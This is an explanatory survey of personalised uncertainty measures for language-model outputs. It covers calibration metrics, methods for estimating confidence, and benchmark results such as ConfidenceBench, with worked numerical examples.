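# Personalised uncertainty measures for language-model outputs

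## What personalised uncertainty means and how calibration is measured

Language models sometimes produce false statements, which often read just like true ones. Uncertainty quantification measures how likely an output is to be wrong, or how much it could have varied. The measure may come from the probabilities the model computes for each word, from a percentage the model writes in its answer, or from a comparison of several answers to the same question. Researchers usually judge such measures by their average performance over a large set of test questions. Personalised uncertainty quantification fits the measures to the person or case concerned, to what the model has learned about its user, or to how that user reads and acts on the result.

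A model's confidence can be calibrated on average but too high or too low for particular groups of users. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and states 80% confidence in every answer. It gets 680 of group A's 800 questions right (85%) and 120 of group B's 200 questions right (60%). Overall, 800 of the 1,000 answers are right (80%), so its confidence is perfectly calibrated on average. But that confidence is 5 points too low for group A and 20 points too high for group B. The two errors cancel because group A is four times the size of group B.

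The groups can be the people who ask, the people asked about, or topics. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is perfectly calibrated overall but overconfident about academic citations and underconfident about state capitals. (Multicalibration is the stricter requirement that confidence be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once.) In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024), Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found a real case in Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. They asked it for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored its confidence by checking whether repeated answers agreed. Over the whole set, confidence was close to the share of correct answers. When they split the people by nationality, calibration was still satisfactory for Americans and the French but very poor for almost all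 Indian and Chinese people. Mistral-7B is long out of date, but overconfidence in one group and underconfidence in another can cancel out in any model's overall average.

### Where the idea was set out

*Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, sets out the research programme. The article grew out of workshops that the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, held with the drug company Roche in 2022 and 2023. Four of the researchers had already argued for personalised uncertainty in medicine in a letter, *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2023).

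Suppose a clinical system predicts that a patient does not have a disease, but with very high uncertainty. For practical purposes, that patient's prognosis is unknown. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that a confident prediction of a moderate outcome would be more reassuring, because it would rule out the worst. Uncertainty may be higher for one patient than another because the training data include few similar people, a genetic test is missing, or the condition is rare. In genomics, 86% of the data come from people of European ancestry, and risk scores built on those data perform markedly worse for everyone else. A single accuracy figure for the whole test set does not show these differences between patients.

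They ask for rigorous uncertainty measures attached to each prediction, and ultimately for guarantees that the probability of error is the same for every individual. They favour conformal prediction, which turns a prediction into a set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate. In its standard form, the method guarantees this rate only on average over all cases. They also think this work will have real impact only if the decision-maker and the person affected can both understand the result.

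Generative AI is the last of their eight "grand challenges", and they single it out for two reasons. First, a system that predicts blood pressure can give a range, and one that picks a diagnosis can give a short list, but a paragraph of text has no obvious range. In their example, one sentence gives 1930 as Neil Armstrong's year of birth, and another gives it as the year of birth of the first person to walk on the moon. The wording differs but the important content is the same, so a measure of variation in wording would overstate the uncertainty that matters. They suggest picking out the key facts in an output and assessing those. Second, the tolerable amount of uncertainty depends on the use. Variety is welcome in artwork or poetry but not in a summary of a long document, and for synthetic clinical data they want strict guarantees at the level of the individual.

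The article is mainly about predictions that concern individuals, such as a patient, a borrower or a suspect. Its section on generative AI is short and offers a direction more than a method. Chatbot users often ask about something other than a person, such as a point of law or a film, and it is then less clear what to personalise. Delacroix, Robinson and colleagues (2025) also question the focus on numbers, arguing in *Beyond Quantification* that many of the uncertainties that matter most in healthcare, education and law are hard to capture with probabilistic measures.

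### Three things to personalise

Personalised uncertainty can mean that the estimate itself is personalised. The probability that an answer is right can differ by person or group, as it does between A and B, and a personalised estimate would be 85% for A and 60% for B. Chakraborti and colleagues mostly use the term in this sense.

Personalised uncertainty can also refer to how certain the model is about the user. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe a woman who tells an assistant that she prefers savoury food, later mentions exploring local bakeries, and eventually says that she has come to enjoy something sweet. Her preference is first established, then uncertain, then revised. An assistant that brings up savoury food at all three points has retrieved her history correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. This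 uncertainty is about what she prefers, so it would remain even if every recipe the assistant produced were flawless.

People want a model to treat uncertain or revised preferences differently from established ones. In a study of 500 dialogues with three annotators each, Dey and colleagues found that the annotators preferred a reply that acted directly on the stored preference in 90.4% of cases when the preference was established, 8.5% when it was uncertain and 6.2% when it had been revised. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7, then wrote their own replies. On average they took a suitable approach 83.1% of the time for established preferences, 36.9% for uncertain ones and 47.9% for revised ones. When choosing among four ready-made replies, the same models picked a suitable one in 82.4% of the uncertain cases, but this score is somewhat inflated because two of the four replies were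 acceptable and guessing would score 50%. There is stronger evidence that the models' weakness is in selecting an approach unprompted, because when told which approach to use, they carried it out on 95% of turns. The personas and conversations were synthetic, and a jury of language models classified the written replies, so the percentages are better evidence of the pattern than of how often real users encounter it.

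The last candidate is how uncertainty is expressed and used. Users see the text but not the probabilities behind it, and two readers may take "probably" to mean different things. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that a chatbot could give much more than a percentage by explaining the competing possibilities, why it cannot decide between them, and what information would settle the matter. They accept that a plain number is better when the reader is another program, which needs only a threshold for abstaining (declining to answer).

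These can fail independently. Suppose someone puts a question to the model from the worked example, and the model has no idea which group the person belongs to. If A and B are equally likely, the best available confidence is 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 60% = 72.5%, which is right for neither group. Learning more about the user would move it to 85% or 60%. Kirchhof and colleagues write the general case in the same form, for a model that does not yet know which task $t$ the user has in mind when giving the input $x$:

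$$P(y \mid x) = \int P(y \mid t)\,P(t \mid x)\,dt$$

The distribution over outputs $y$ is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by how likely each one is. Even if the model's estimate of 60% is correct, it does not help a reader who treats 60% as enough reason to go ahead.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself. If a coin may be bent, not knowing whether it is bent, or how far, is epistemic uncertainty, and a few hundred tosses would remove most of it. The uncertainty about how the next toss will land would remain, and this is aleatoric. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, applies this distinction to language models, noting that for a fair coin, no extra context or training data would allow a better prediction of heads than 50%.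 A model can therefore be right to have full confidence in the answer "the chance is 50%".

In language, aleatoric uncertainty also covers questions with several valid answers. Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are usually separated because they call for different responses. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) recommends retrieval or further training where the model lacks knowledge, and abstention where the question is ambiguous.

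The distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not clear-cut. Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought with conflicting principles. For example, if we know only that a coin has either two heads or two tails, epistemic uncertainty is maximal when defined as disagreement between the remaining hypotheses, because they predict opposite results, but almost minimal when defined by the number of remaining hypotheses, because only two are left. The two kinds of uncertainty are also hard to estimate separately in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments, across a wide range of methods, in which the supposedly separate measures had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999.

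Conversation further blurs the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty, which matters for personalisation. "When did the first Harry Potter movie come out?" has different answers in different countries. A chatbot can reduce that uncertainty by asking where the user lives, but a system that must reply at once cannot. A 2020 count cited by Kirchhof and colleagues found such ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a dataset of Google queries. Abstaining seems a poor response to most of them when a single follow-up question would resolve the ambiguity. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on what the system may ask and what the user can tell it, and the labels mean little unless both are specified.

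### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and frequency. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave the definition that most later work uses: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, with $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, $Y$ the truth and $\hat{P}$ the confidence,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

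No finite test can check this for every possible value of $p$, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $|B_m|$ the number in bin $m$, $\text{acc}$ the share of them that are correct and $\text{conf}$ their mean confidence. The Brier score works answer by answer and needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $\hat{p}_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

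$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{p}_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score. For example, a model might give ten answers, five with confidence 0.9, of which four are right, and five with confidence 0.6, of which two are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.1 in the first bin and 0.2 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. For the Brier score, the squared error at confidence 0.9 is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.6, it is 0.16 for a right answer and 0.36 for a wrong one. The total is 4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 2.25, and dividing by ten gives a Brier score of 0.225.

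Neither number isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten answers form 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, of which 12 win, 10 tie and 2 lose, giving an AUROC of 17/24, or about 0.71.

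Now keep the same ten answers and change only the confidence attached to them.

| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five (four right), 0.6 on five (two right) | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 on all ten | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 on the six right, 0.95 on the four wrong | 0.374 | 0.361 | 1.00 |

The middle row, a constant confidence of 0.6, is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to check. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model that always outputs its average accuracy can look well calibrated while giving no information about which answers are likely to be wrong. The Brier score rates the constant slightly worse than the first row, even though the constant has the better ECE, because the Brier score also rewards resolution, which is how far accuracy differs between confidence levels. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the score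 splits into calibration error, minus resolution, plus the uncertainty of the outcomes. For the first row, this is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225. For the constant, calibration error and resolution are both zero, so the score is 0.240.

The bottom row shows the reverse case, where the ranking is perfect but the confidence values are badly calibrated. Milder versions occur in practice. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found strong discrimination together with high ECE across several model families. This fault is easier to repair than constant confidence, which no rescaling can turn into a ranking. Lowering all the values while keeping their order leaves AUROC unchanged and can make confidence match accuracy.

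A formula that takes only the score as input cannot help group B either, because every answer in the worked example has a score of 0.8 and all 1,000 would get the same new value. The model needs information that distinguishes the groups. It could then assign confidence of 0.85 to A and 0.6 to B, which would cut the Brier score from 0.16 to 0.15 and raise AUROC from 0.5 to 0.625, while the ECE would stay at zero. Statisticians call the 0.01 difference in Brier score grouping loss, the increase that comes from giving one score to cases whose true chances of being correct differ.

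That figure looks tiny, but grouping loss is also an average, so a small group adds little to it even when the model does badly on that group. In the birth-date test, where results were so poor for Indian and Chinese people, Chen and colleagues estimated a grouping loss of at least 0.0021, against a Brier score of 0.114. The direct remedy is to compute the calibration error separately for each group, which gives 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B.

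Developers seldom publish even an overall calibration figure. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration figures in any of them, though they present the review as an illustration, not a full survey. Figures by group are harder to produce because each is based on fewer answers. With 200 answers from group B, the measured 60% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so the gap from 80% is clear. With 20 answers, the margin would be about 21 points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

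## How confidence is estimated, and how the methods compare on benchmarks

Measuring calibration or discrimination requires a confidence score for every answer. Black-box methods compute this score using only the text the model returns, so anyone with a chat window can apply them. White-box methods also need the model's probabilities or internal activations. Companies that sell access to a model often withhold both, as Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*.

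### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question $x$ and the tokens so far, and then picks one. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

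The simplest method multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in an answer and uses the product as the confidence. A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, for example, gets a confidence of 0.684. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the probabilities as it writes.

This measure gives long answers low scores. A hundred tokens with a probability of 0.99 each have a joint probability of only 0.37, even if nothing in the answer is in doubt. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging the log-probabilities over the tokens, but length can be a useful clue. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) compared 46 estimators on several tasks, including RAGTruth, where models answer from documents supplied to them. On RAGTruth, counting the tokens in the output gave an AUROC of 0.69, while perplexity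 gave 0.44, slightly worse than chance.

A more basic problem is that a model can divide its probability between two phrasings of the same fact, as in the Neil Armstrong example. Each phrasing then has a lower probability than the fact itself.

### Agreement among repeated samples

Sampling methods get round the wording problem by comparing meanings. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and a second program checks how far the answers agree. In semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. A smaller language model trained to recognise implication usually makes that judgement. The method then computes the entropy, a measure of spread, over the groups:

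$$H = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of samples in group $k$. Suppose ten samples fall into three groups by meaning, of sizes seven, two and one. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230, or about 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If all ten samples have the same meaning, the only share is 1 and the entropy is 0, since ln 1 = 0. If all ten have different meanings, the entropy is ln 10, or about 2.30 nats, which is the maximum for ten samples.

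Counting samples in this way needs only the text. The original version weights each meaning by the probabilities of its answers, so it also needs those probabilities. Other black-box methods skip the grouping and score the similarity of every pair of answers. The degree-matrix method, for instance, amounts to the average dissimilarity over all pairs. If answers with the same meaning have similarity 1 and all others 0, the ten samples give 1 − (49 + 4 + 1)/100 = 0.46. All these methods multiply the computation needed to answer a question, since ten samples require generating ten times as much text as one, and the answers must then be compared.

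A model's sampled answers can agree and still be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong birth date ten times, its semantic entropy is 0, as it would be if all ten answers were correct. Taking more samples does not help, because a model that gives the wrong date 99% of the time will repeat it in most of the new samples. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a mathematical question to Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, whose sampled answers agreed on a wrong result.

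Sampling still works reasonably well on average, because a model with low average error cannot be confidently wrong very often. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) prove this in *The Illusion of Certainty* for questions with a single right answer. They measure the model's error on a question as −ln of the probability it gives to the right answer, so a confident mistake counts as a large error. Suppose the average error is 0.2 nats, and the entropy is below 0.2 nats on 80% of the questions. Entropy that low means that one answer has at least about 95% of the probability. If that answer is wrong, the right answer has at most about 5%, and the error is at least −ln 0.05, or about 3.0 nats. With an average error of 0.2, at most 0.2 / (3.0 × 0.8), or about 8%, of the low-entropy answers can therefore be wrong.

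The 8% limit holds only across all the questions. Suppose group B, the smaller group in the earlier example, asked a fifth of the questions that received low-entropy answers. If all the confident mistakes were in answers to that group, about 42% of the confident answers it received could be wrong without exceeding the limit.

### Asking the model, or reading its activations

In P(True), the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true. The confidence is the probability it gives to the word "True". This takes one extra call to the model. According to Vashurin and colleagues, Kadavath and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2022, found that it beat sequence probability for large models, of about 70 billion parameters or more. The method depends on the model's ability to recognise a mistake it has just made, and the check adds its own uncertainty to that of the answer.

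Stated confidence is a still simpler method, in which the model writes a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure", either with the answer or when asked afterwards. This works in any chat window and takes a few extra tokens or one more call. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it may not match the model's token probabilities or its accuracy.

Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes text. Researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the activations, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them how likely the model is to be wrong. A trained probe adds almost no computation and can estimate this before the model starts its answer. Tomov and colleagues, for example, used the activations at the last token of the question. The method requires access to the model's internals and a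 set of labelled questions, and a probe trained on trivia may not work on questions about medicine.

Activations may show uncertainty that isn't visible in repeated answers. In the mathematical example from Liang and colleagues, the samples agreed, but the activations were close to a pattern associated with uncertainty. Training a model to follow instructions may also make its outputs less informative about its uncertainty. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) found that such training significantly worsened calibration, and that uncertainty resembling people's was easier to detect in activations than in outputs.

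### Comparing different models

A second model may not repeat the mistake that the first one makes every time. To compare several models, researchers estimate how each divides its probability among the possible answers, average these distributions, and compute the mutual information:

$$\text{MI} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

Mutual information is the entropy of the average distribution $\bar{p}$ minus the average entropy of the $M$ models. If three models are each certain of a different answer, the average distribution gives each answer a third, with an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10. Each model's entropy is 0, so the mutual information is 1.10. If the three models are instead split 70/20/10 over the same answers, the mutual information is 0.80 − 0.80 = 0, because they are unsure in the same way. It is also 0 if all three are certain of the same wrong answer, which can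 easily happen when they have learned from similar text.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Agreement among samples | Text only, or token probabilities as well | Several more answers, and comparing them |
| P(True) | Token probabilities, though text-only versions exist | One more call |
| Stated confidence | Text only | A few tokens or one more call |
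| Classifier on activations | Activations and labelled questions | Training, then almost none |
| Comparison across models | Answers from several models | Running every model, often several times |

### Comparisons across tasks

Developers of these methods long tested them on different tasks and with different measures, which made the results hard to compare. Vashurin and colleagues tested 29 methods on one benchmark with eleven tasks, covering question answering, translation, summarisation and the fact-checking of individual claims in English, Chinese, Arabic and Russian. They observe that methods based on token probabilities, which take little compute, often perform about as well as more demanding ones. These methods are also more practical for long answers because they can score each claim separately. This is harder with sampling, since a second version of a biography may omit the claim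 being scored.

The benchmark also covers converting raw scores into values users can understand, since an entropy of 0.80 means little to most people. One method sorts a set of labelled answers into bins by score and reports the average quality in each bin. If past answers with an entropy near 0.80 were right 60% of the time, a new answer with that entropy gets a confidence of 60%. But that figure is based on the people and questions in the labelled set, so it may be too high or too low for someone whose questions are different.

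Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, tested 21 methods on trivia questions (TriviaQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming problems (HumanEval), using seven measures of ranking, calibration and the trade-off between answering and abstaining. Sixteen of the methods applied when the models gave answers without showing their reasoning. These sixteen were ranked overall using small Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Two sampling methods ranked highest, the degree matrix and a close relative that estimates the number of distinct meanings. Plain sequence probability came next, ahead of every other method that needs only one answer. Methods in which the model judges its own answer ranked lower.

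The methods' performance varied a lot between tasks, which the overall ranking does not show. For Qwen3-1.7B, the smaller of the two Qwen3 models, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.71 on trivia and the degree matrix 0.70. On the programming problems, perplexity had 0.64 and the degree matrix 0.55, though with only 164 problems each figure had an error of about 0.04. On mathematics, both were below chance, with perplexity at 0.39 and the degree matrix at 0.46. Those two figures are based on only a handful of correct answers, because the model had no room to show its working.

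Scores that ranked well were also not necessarily usable as probabilities. On trivia, the degree matrix had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.50, and perplexity was worse, at 0.74. Anyone who wants to show such scores to users would first have to convert them into calibrated probabilities.

The low rank of self-judgement may be specific to small models. Ou and colleagues found that self-judgement methods varied less between tasks than the other methods, and worked about 7% to 10% better in the larger model of each family. Results for GPT-4.1, a much more capable model from 2025, are consistent with this. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) separately tested models' stated confidence on questions with one right answer. GPT-4.1 scored 0.855, against 0.427 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.437 for Gemma-3-12B. These scores are prediction-rejection ratios, which measure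 how much the quality of the remaining answers improves as the least confident ones are removed. Rejecting answers at random scores 0, and a perfect ordering scores 1.

### Questions with several answers or several meanings

Most benchmarks use questions with one right answer, so any spread in the model's answers suggests a lack of knowledge. Goloburda and colleagues tested what happens when answers vary for other reasons. They began with questions that have a list of correct answers and used GPT-5 to write three versions of each, which human annotators then checked and corrected. The first version had a single right answer. The second accepted any answer on the list, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War". The third was the single-answer version with a key detail removed, so that nobody could answer it without asking what was meant. This gave 539 questions of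 each type.

They then ran 16 methods on five models. GPT-5 marked the answers, and on the unclear questions it counted only a request for clarification as correct. The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio for five of the methods, averaged over the models.

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
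| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Degree matrix | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

Every method did worse when uncertainty came from more than a lack of knowledge. Semantic density, which combines token probabilities with similarity of meaning, was best on questions with one right answer but fell behind plain sequence probability when all three types were mixed. The degree matrix, which tied for first in the ranking by Ou and colleagues, was fourth from the bottom on the mixed set. Semantic entropy, which requires generating several extra answers, was only 0.01 ahead of sequence probability on that set.

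Confidence estimates are too low when a question has several right answers. If there are $N$ equally good answers and the model knows all of them, each gets a probability of $1/N$, so a correct answer has an uncertainty score of $\ln N$, or 1.39 nats when there are four. Sampling has the same problem, because a model that knows four good answers will tend to vary between them.

Unclear questions make confidence too high. The models almost never asked for clarification. They chose one reading, often the same one in every sample, so their answers agreed. Their uncertainty was lower on these questions than on clear questions that they got wrong. This matters for personalisation because the right reading can depend on the user. For example, all ten samples may give the same release date for the Harry Potter film, but for the wrong country. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) proposes estimating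 this uncertainty from the possible readings of the question instead of the spread of the answers.

Tomov and colleagues studied questions that have several correct answers however clearly the user phrases them, such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. They show that one cannot tell from the model's answers alone how much of their spread comes from ignorance. The ten samples had shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the true distribution of answers has the same shares, the model's error is zero. If the third answer is the only correct one, the error is −ln 0.1, or about 2.30 nats. The entropy is 0.80 nats in both cases, and any other score calculated from the shares alone would also be the same in both.

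Comparing models does not solve this either. If three models each assign all their probability to a different medication, and the three medications are equally valid, mutual information is at its maximum even though the average of the models' predictions matches the true distribution exactly.

To test this, they estimated the true distributions by counting how often the relevant facts appear in Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they found 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, giving probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for two existing sets of questions and called the results MAQA∗ (468 questions) and AmbigQA∗ (2,553). The error on each question was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution is from the true one. The score, like AUROC, is the chance that, given two questions, a method assigns higher uncertainty to the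 one with the larger error. The table shows the range of scores over six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B.

| Method | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA∗ | AmbigQA∗ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Linear classifier on activations | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
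| Small neural network on activations | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Comparison of three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Comparing three models was among the best methods on trivia but no better than chance on MAQA∗. The classifiers did slightly better there, but not well enough to be much use. On the most ambiguous questions, several methods gave higher uncertainty when the model was closer to the truth.

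Despite these results, confidence can still help to spot wrong answers when a question has several right ones. A model that always answers "Elsa" is never wrong, but it counts as mistaken here because it leaves out Anna. When Goloburda and colleagues accepted any valid answer, the methods became weaker but stayed well above chance. Wikipedia counts are also a questionable standard for a personal question, because how often articles mention a diabetes drug is a poor guide to whether it suits a particular patient. Tomov and colleagues checked that other large text collections gave similar distributions, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that models approach such distributions as their training data grow.

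### What the rankings can tell an individual user

Few benchmarks resemble the situations in which people need to know how far to trust an answer. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) examined 40 papers that propose uncertainty methods to help users make decisions, and the 22 benchmarks that at least two of the papers used. They judged that only 6 of the 22 had a meaningful connection to a real task that someone might use a language model for. Five of those 6 also had realistic inputs. Nine of the 22 were hard enough for people to want help.

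Only two benchmarks, Natural Questions and a variant of it, met all three of these criteria. Both were built from real Google searches. TriviaQA failed because people mostly need trivia answers in contests, where they may not use a model. GSM8K failed because most users can do school mathematics themselves. None of the benchmarks involved high stakes, even though two consisted of medical questions.

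The range of tasks was narrow as well. Seventeen of the 22 benchmarks tested question answering or common-sense reasoning, and 15 were multiple choice, a label Devic and colleagues also apply to tasks with fixed categories. Yet only 6.3% of the queries in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, were factual questions. Only one benchmark, AmbigQA, deliberately included aleatoric uncertainty. Of the 19 methods that learn from labelled data, only 10 had been tested on data unlike their training data, the kind a new group of users will produce.

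A benchmark ranking can still help a developer choose which methods to try. Semantic entropy and sequence probability, for example, separate right answers from wrong ones fairly well on factual questions with one right answer. The ranking also helps show whether a method that needs more computation performs well enough to justify it. An ordinary user in a chat window can only repeat the question or ask the model how confident it is. The comparisons support doubting the answers to a clear factual question when they keep changing, though answers that stay the same may also be wrong.

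A ranking cannot give the probability that a particular answer is right for a particular person. Even a method with a good overall AUROC may fail to separate right answers from wrong ones within that person's group. In the earlier example, giving each group its own confidence raised the AUROC only by distinguishing between the groups. A member of group B would see 60% on every answer and could not use it to decide which ones to check.

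Devic and colleagues discuss two reasonable replies that developers have to these criticisms. The first is that simple benchmarks lay the groundwork for more realistic tests. Devic and colleagues answer that a field can spend years improving the wrong thing. They point to research on explaining AI decisions, which changed course only after studies found that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse. The second reply is that benchmarks are cheap and allow quick progress, while studies with people are slow and expensive. They counter with the example of a sepsis prediction tool from the healthcare software company Epic, which performed poorly in hospitals and lost clinicians' trust. The sepsis case is a good argument for testing a system where people will use it, but it does not show that developers should skip benchmarks, because a method that cannot find errors when the right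 answer is known is unlikely to do better in practice, where the answer is unknown.

Developers can also point out that confidence scores are often read by other programs, and Devic and colleagues accept that the usual measures may already be adequate for deciding when to abstain. Newer benchmarks have begun to fill some of the gaps. Tomov and colleagues and Goloburda and colleagues both deliberately included questions with several valid answers, but they used only factual questions and told the models nothing about who was asking.

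To make confidence estimates suit individual users better, a developer can use benchmark results to choose a method and then check it on questions from the intended users. This check needs enough labelled answers from each group to reveal a gap like group B's.

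## Benchmark tests of the confidence that models state

If a model's stated confidence is calibrated, the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a model to express its uncertainty in words, and in 2023 Tian and colleagues found that the confidence chatbots stated could be better calibrated than their token probabilities. In tests from 2026, the best models' stated confidence was on average within 10 percentage points of their accuracy. A small open model stated an average confidence above 90% but was right only about half the time. In most of these tests, models state their confidence as a number, because readers disagree about what words such as "likely" mean.

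### ConfidenceBench

Fifteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took a test that ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Confidence Bench*. It has 200 multiple-choice questions, 50 of each of four kinds:

- Spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up if someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down on a table.
- Precise arithmetic, such as multiplying the third decimal digit of √867 by √456 and rounding the result (the answer is 85).
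- Word lookup, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book.
- Unknowable facts, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on 1 April 2026.

The first author wrote the questions without help from a language model, and the team keeps them private so that they do not end up in training data.

Each model had to give a letter from A to D and its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The prompt defined 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess among the four options. This probably makes the test easier than an ordinary chat, because the prompt supplies the correct confidence for a guess. Each model answered every question three times. Refusals counted as a random answer with 25% confidence, since leaving them out would have favoured models that refuse the hardest questions. GPT-5 Nano had the highest refusal rate, at 18.7%. Most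 refusals in the benchmark were on the word-lookup questions, usually because a model declined to reproduce copyrighted text.

The main measure is the Brier score. It is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always states 25% has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875.

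| Model | Brier score | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 | 82.7% | 0.086 |
| One human tester | 0.105 | 70.5% | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 0.117 | 76.6% | 0.067 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 0.121 | 75.8% | 0.076 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.131 | 72.1% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.133 | 70.5% | 0.083 |
| GPT-5 (low effort) | 0.141 | 74.9% | 0.078 |
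| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.145 | 69.0% | 0.096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.149 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.183 | 70.8% | 0.110 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.191 | 67.3% | 0.124 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.213 | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.227 | 60.6% | 0.188 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.251 | 57.8% | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 | 55.3% | 0.344 |

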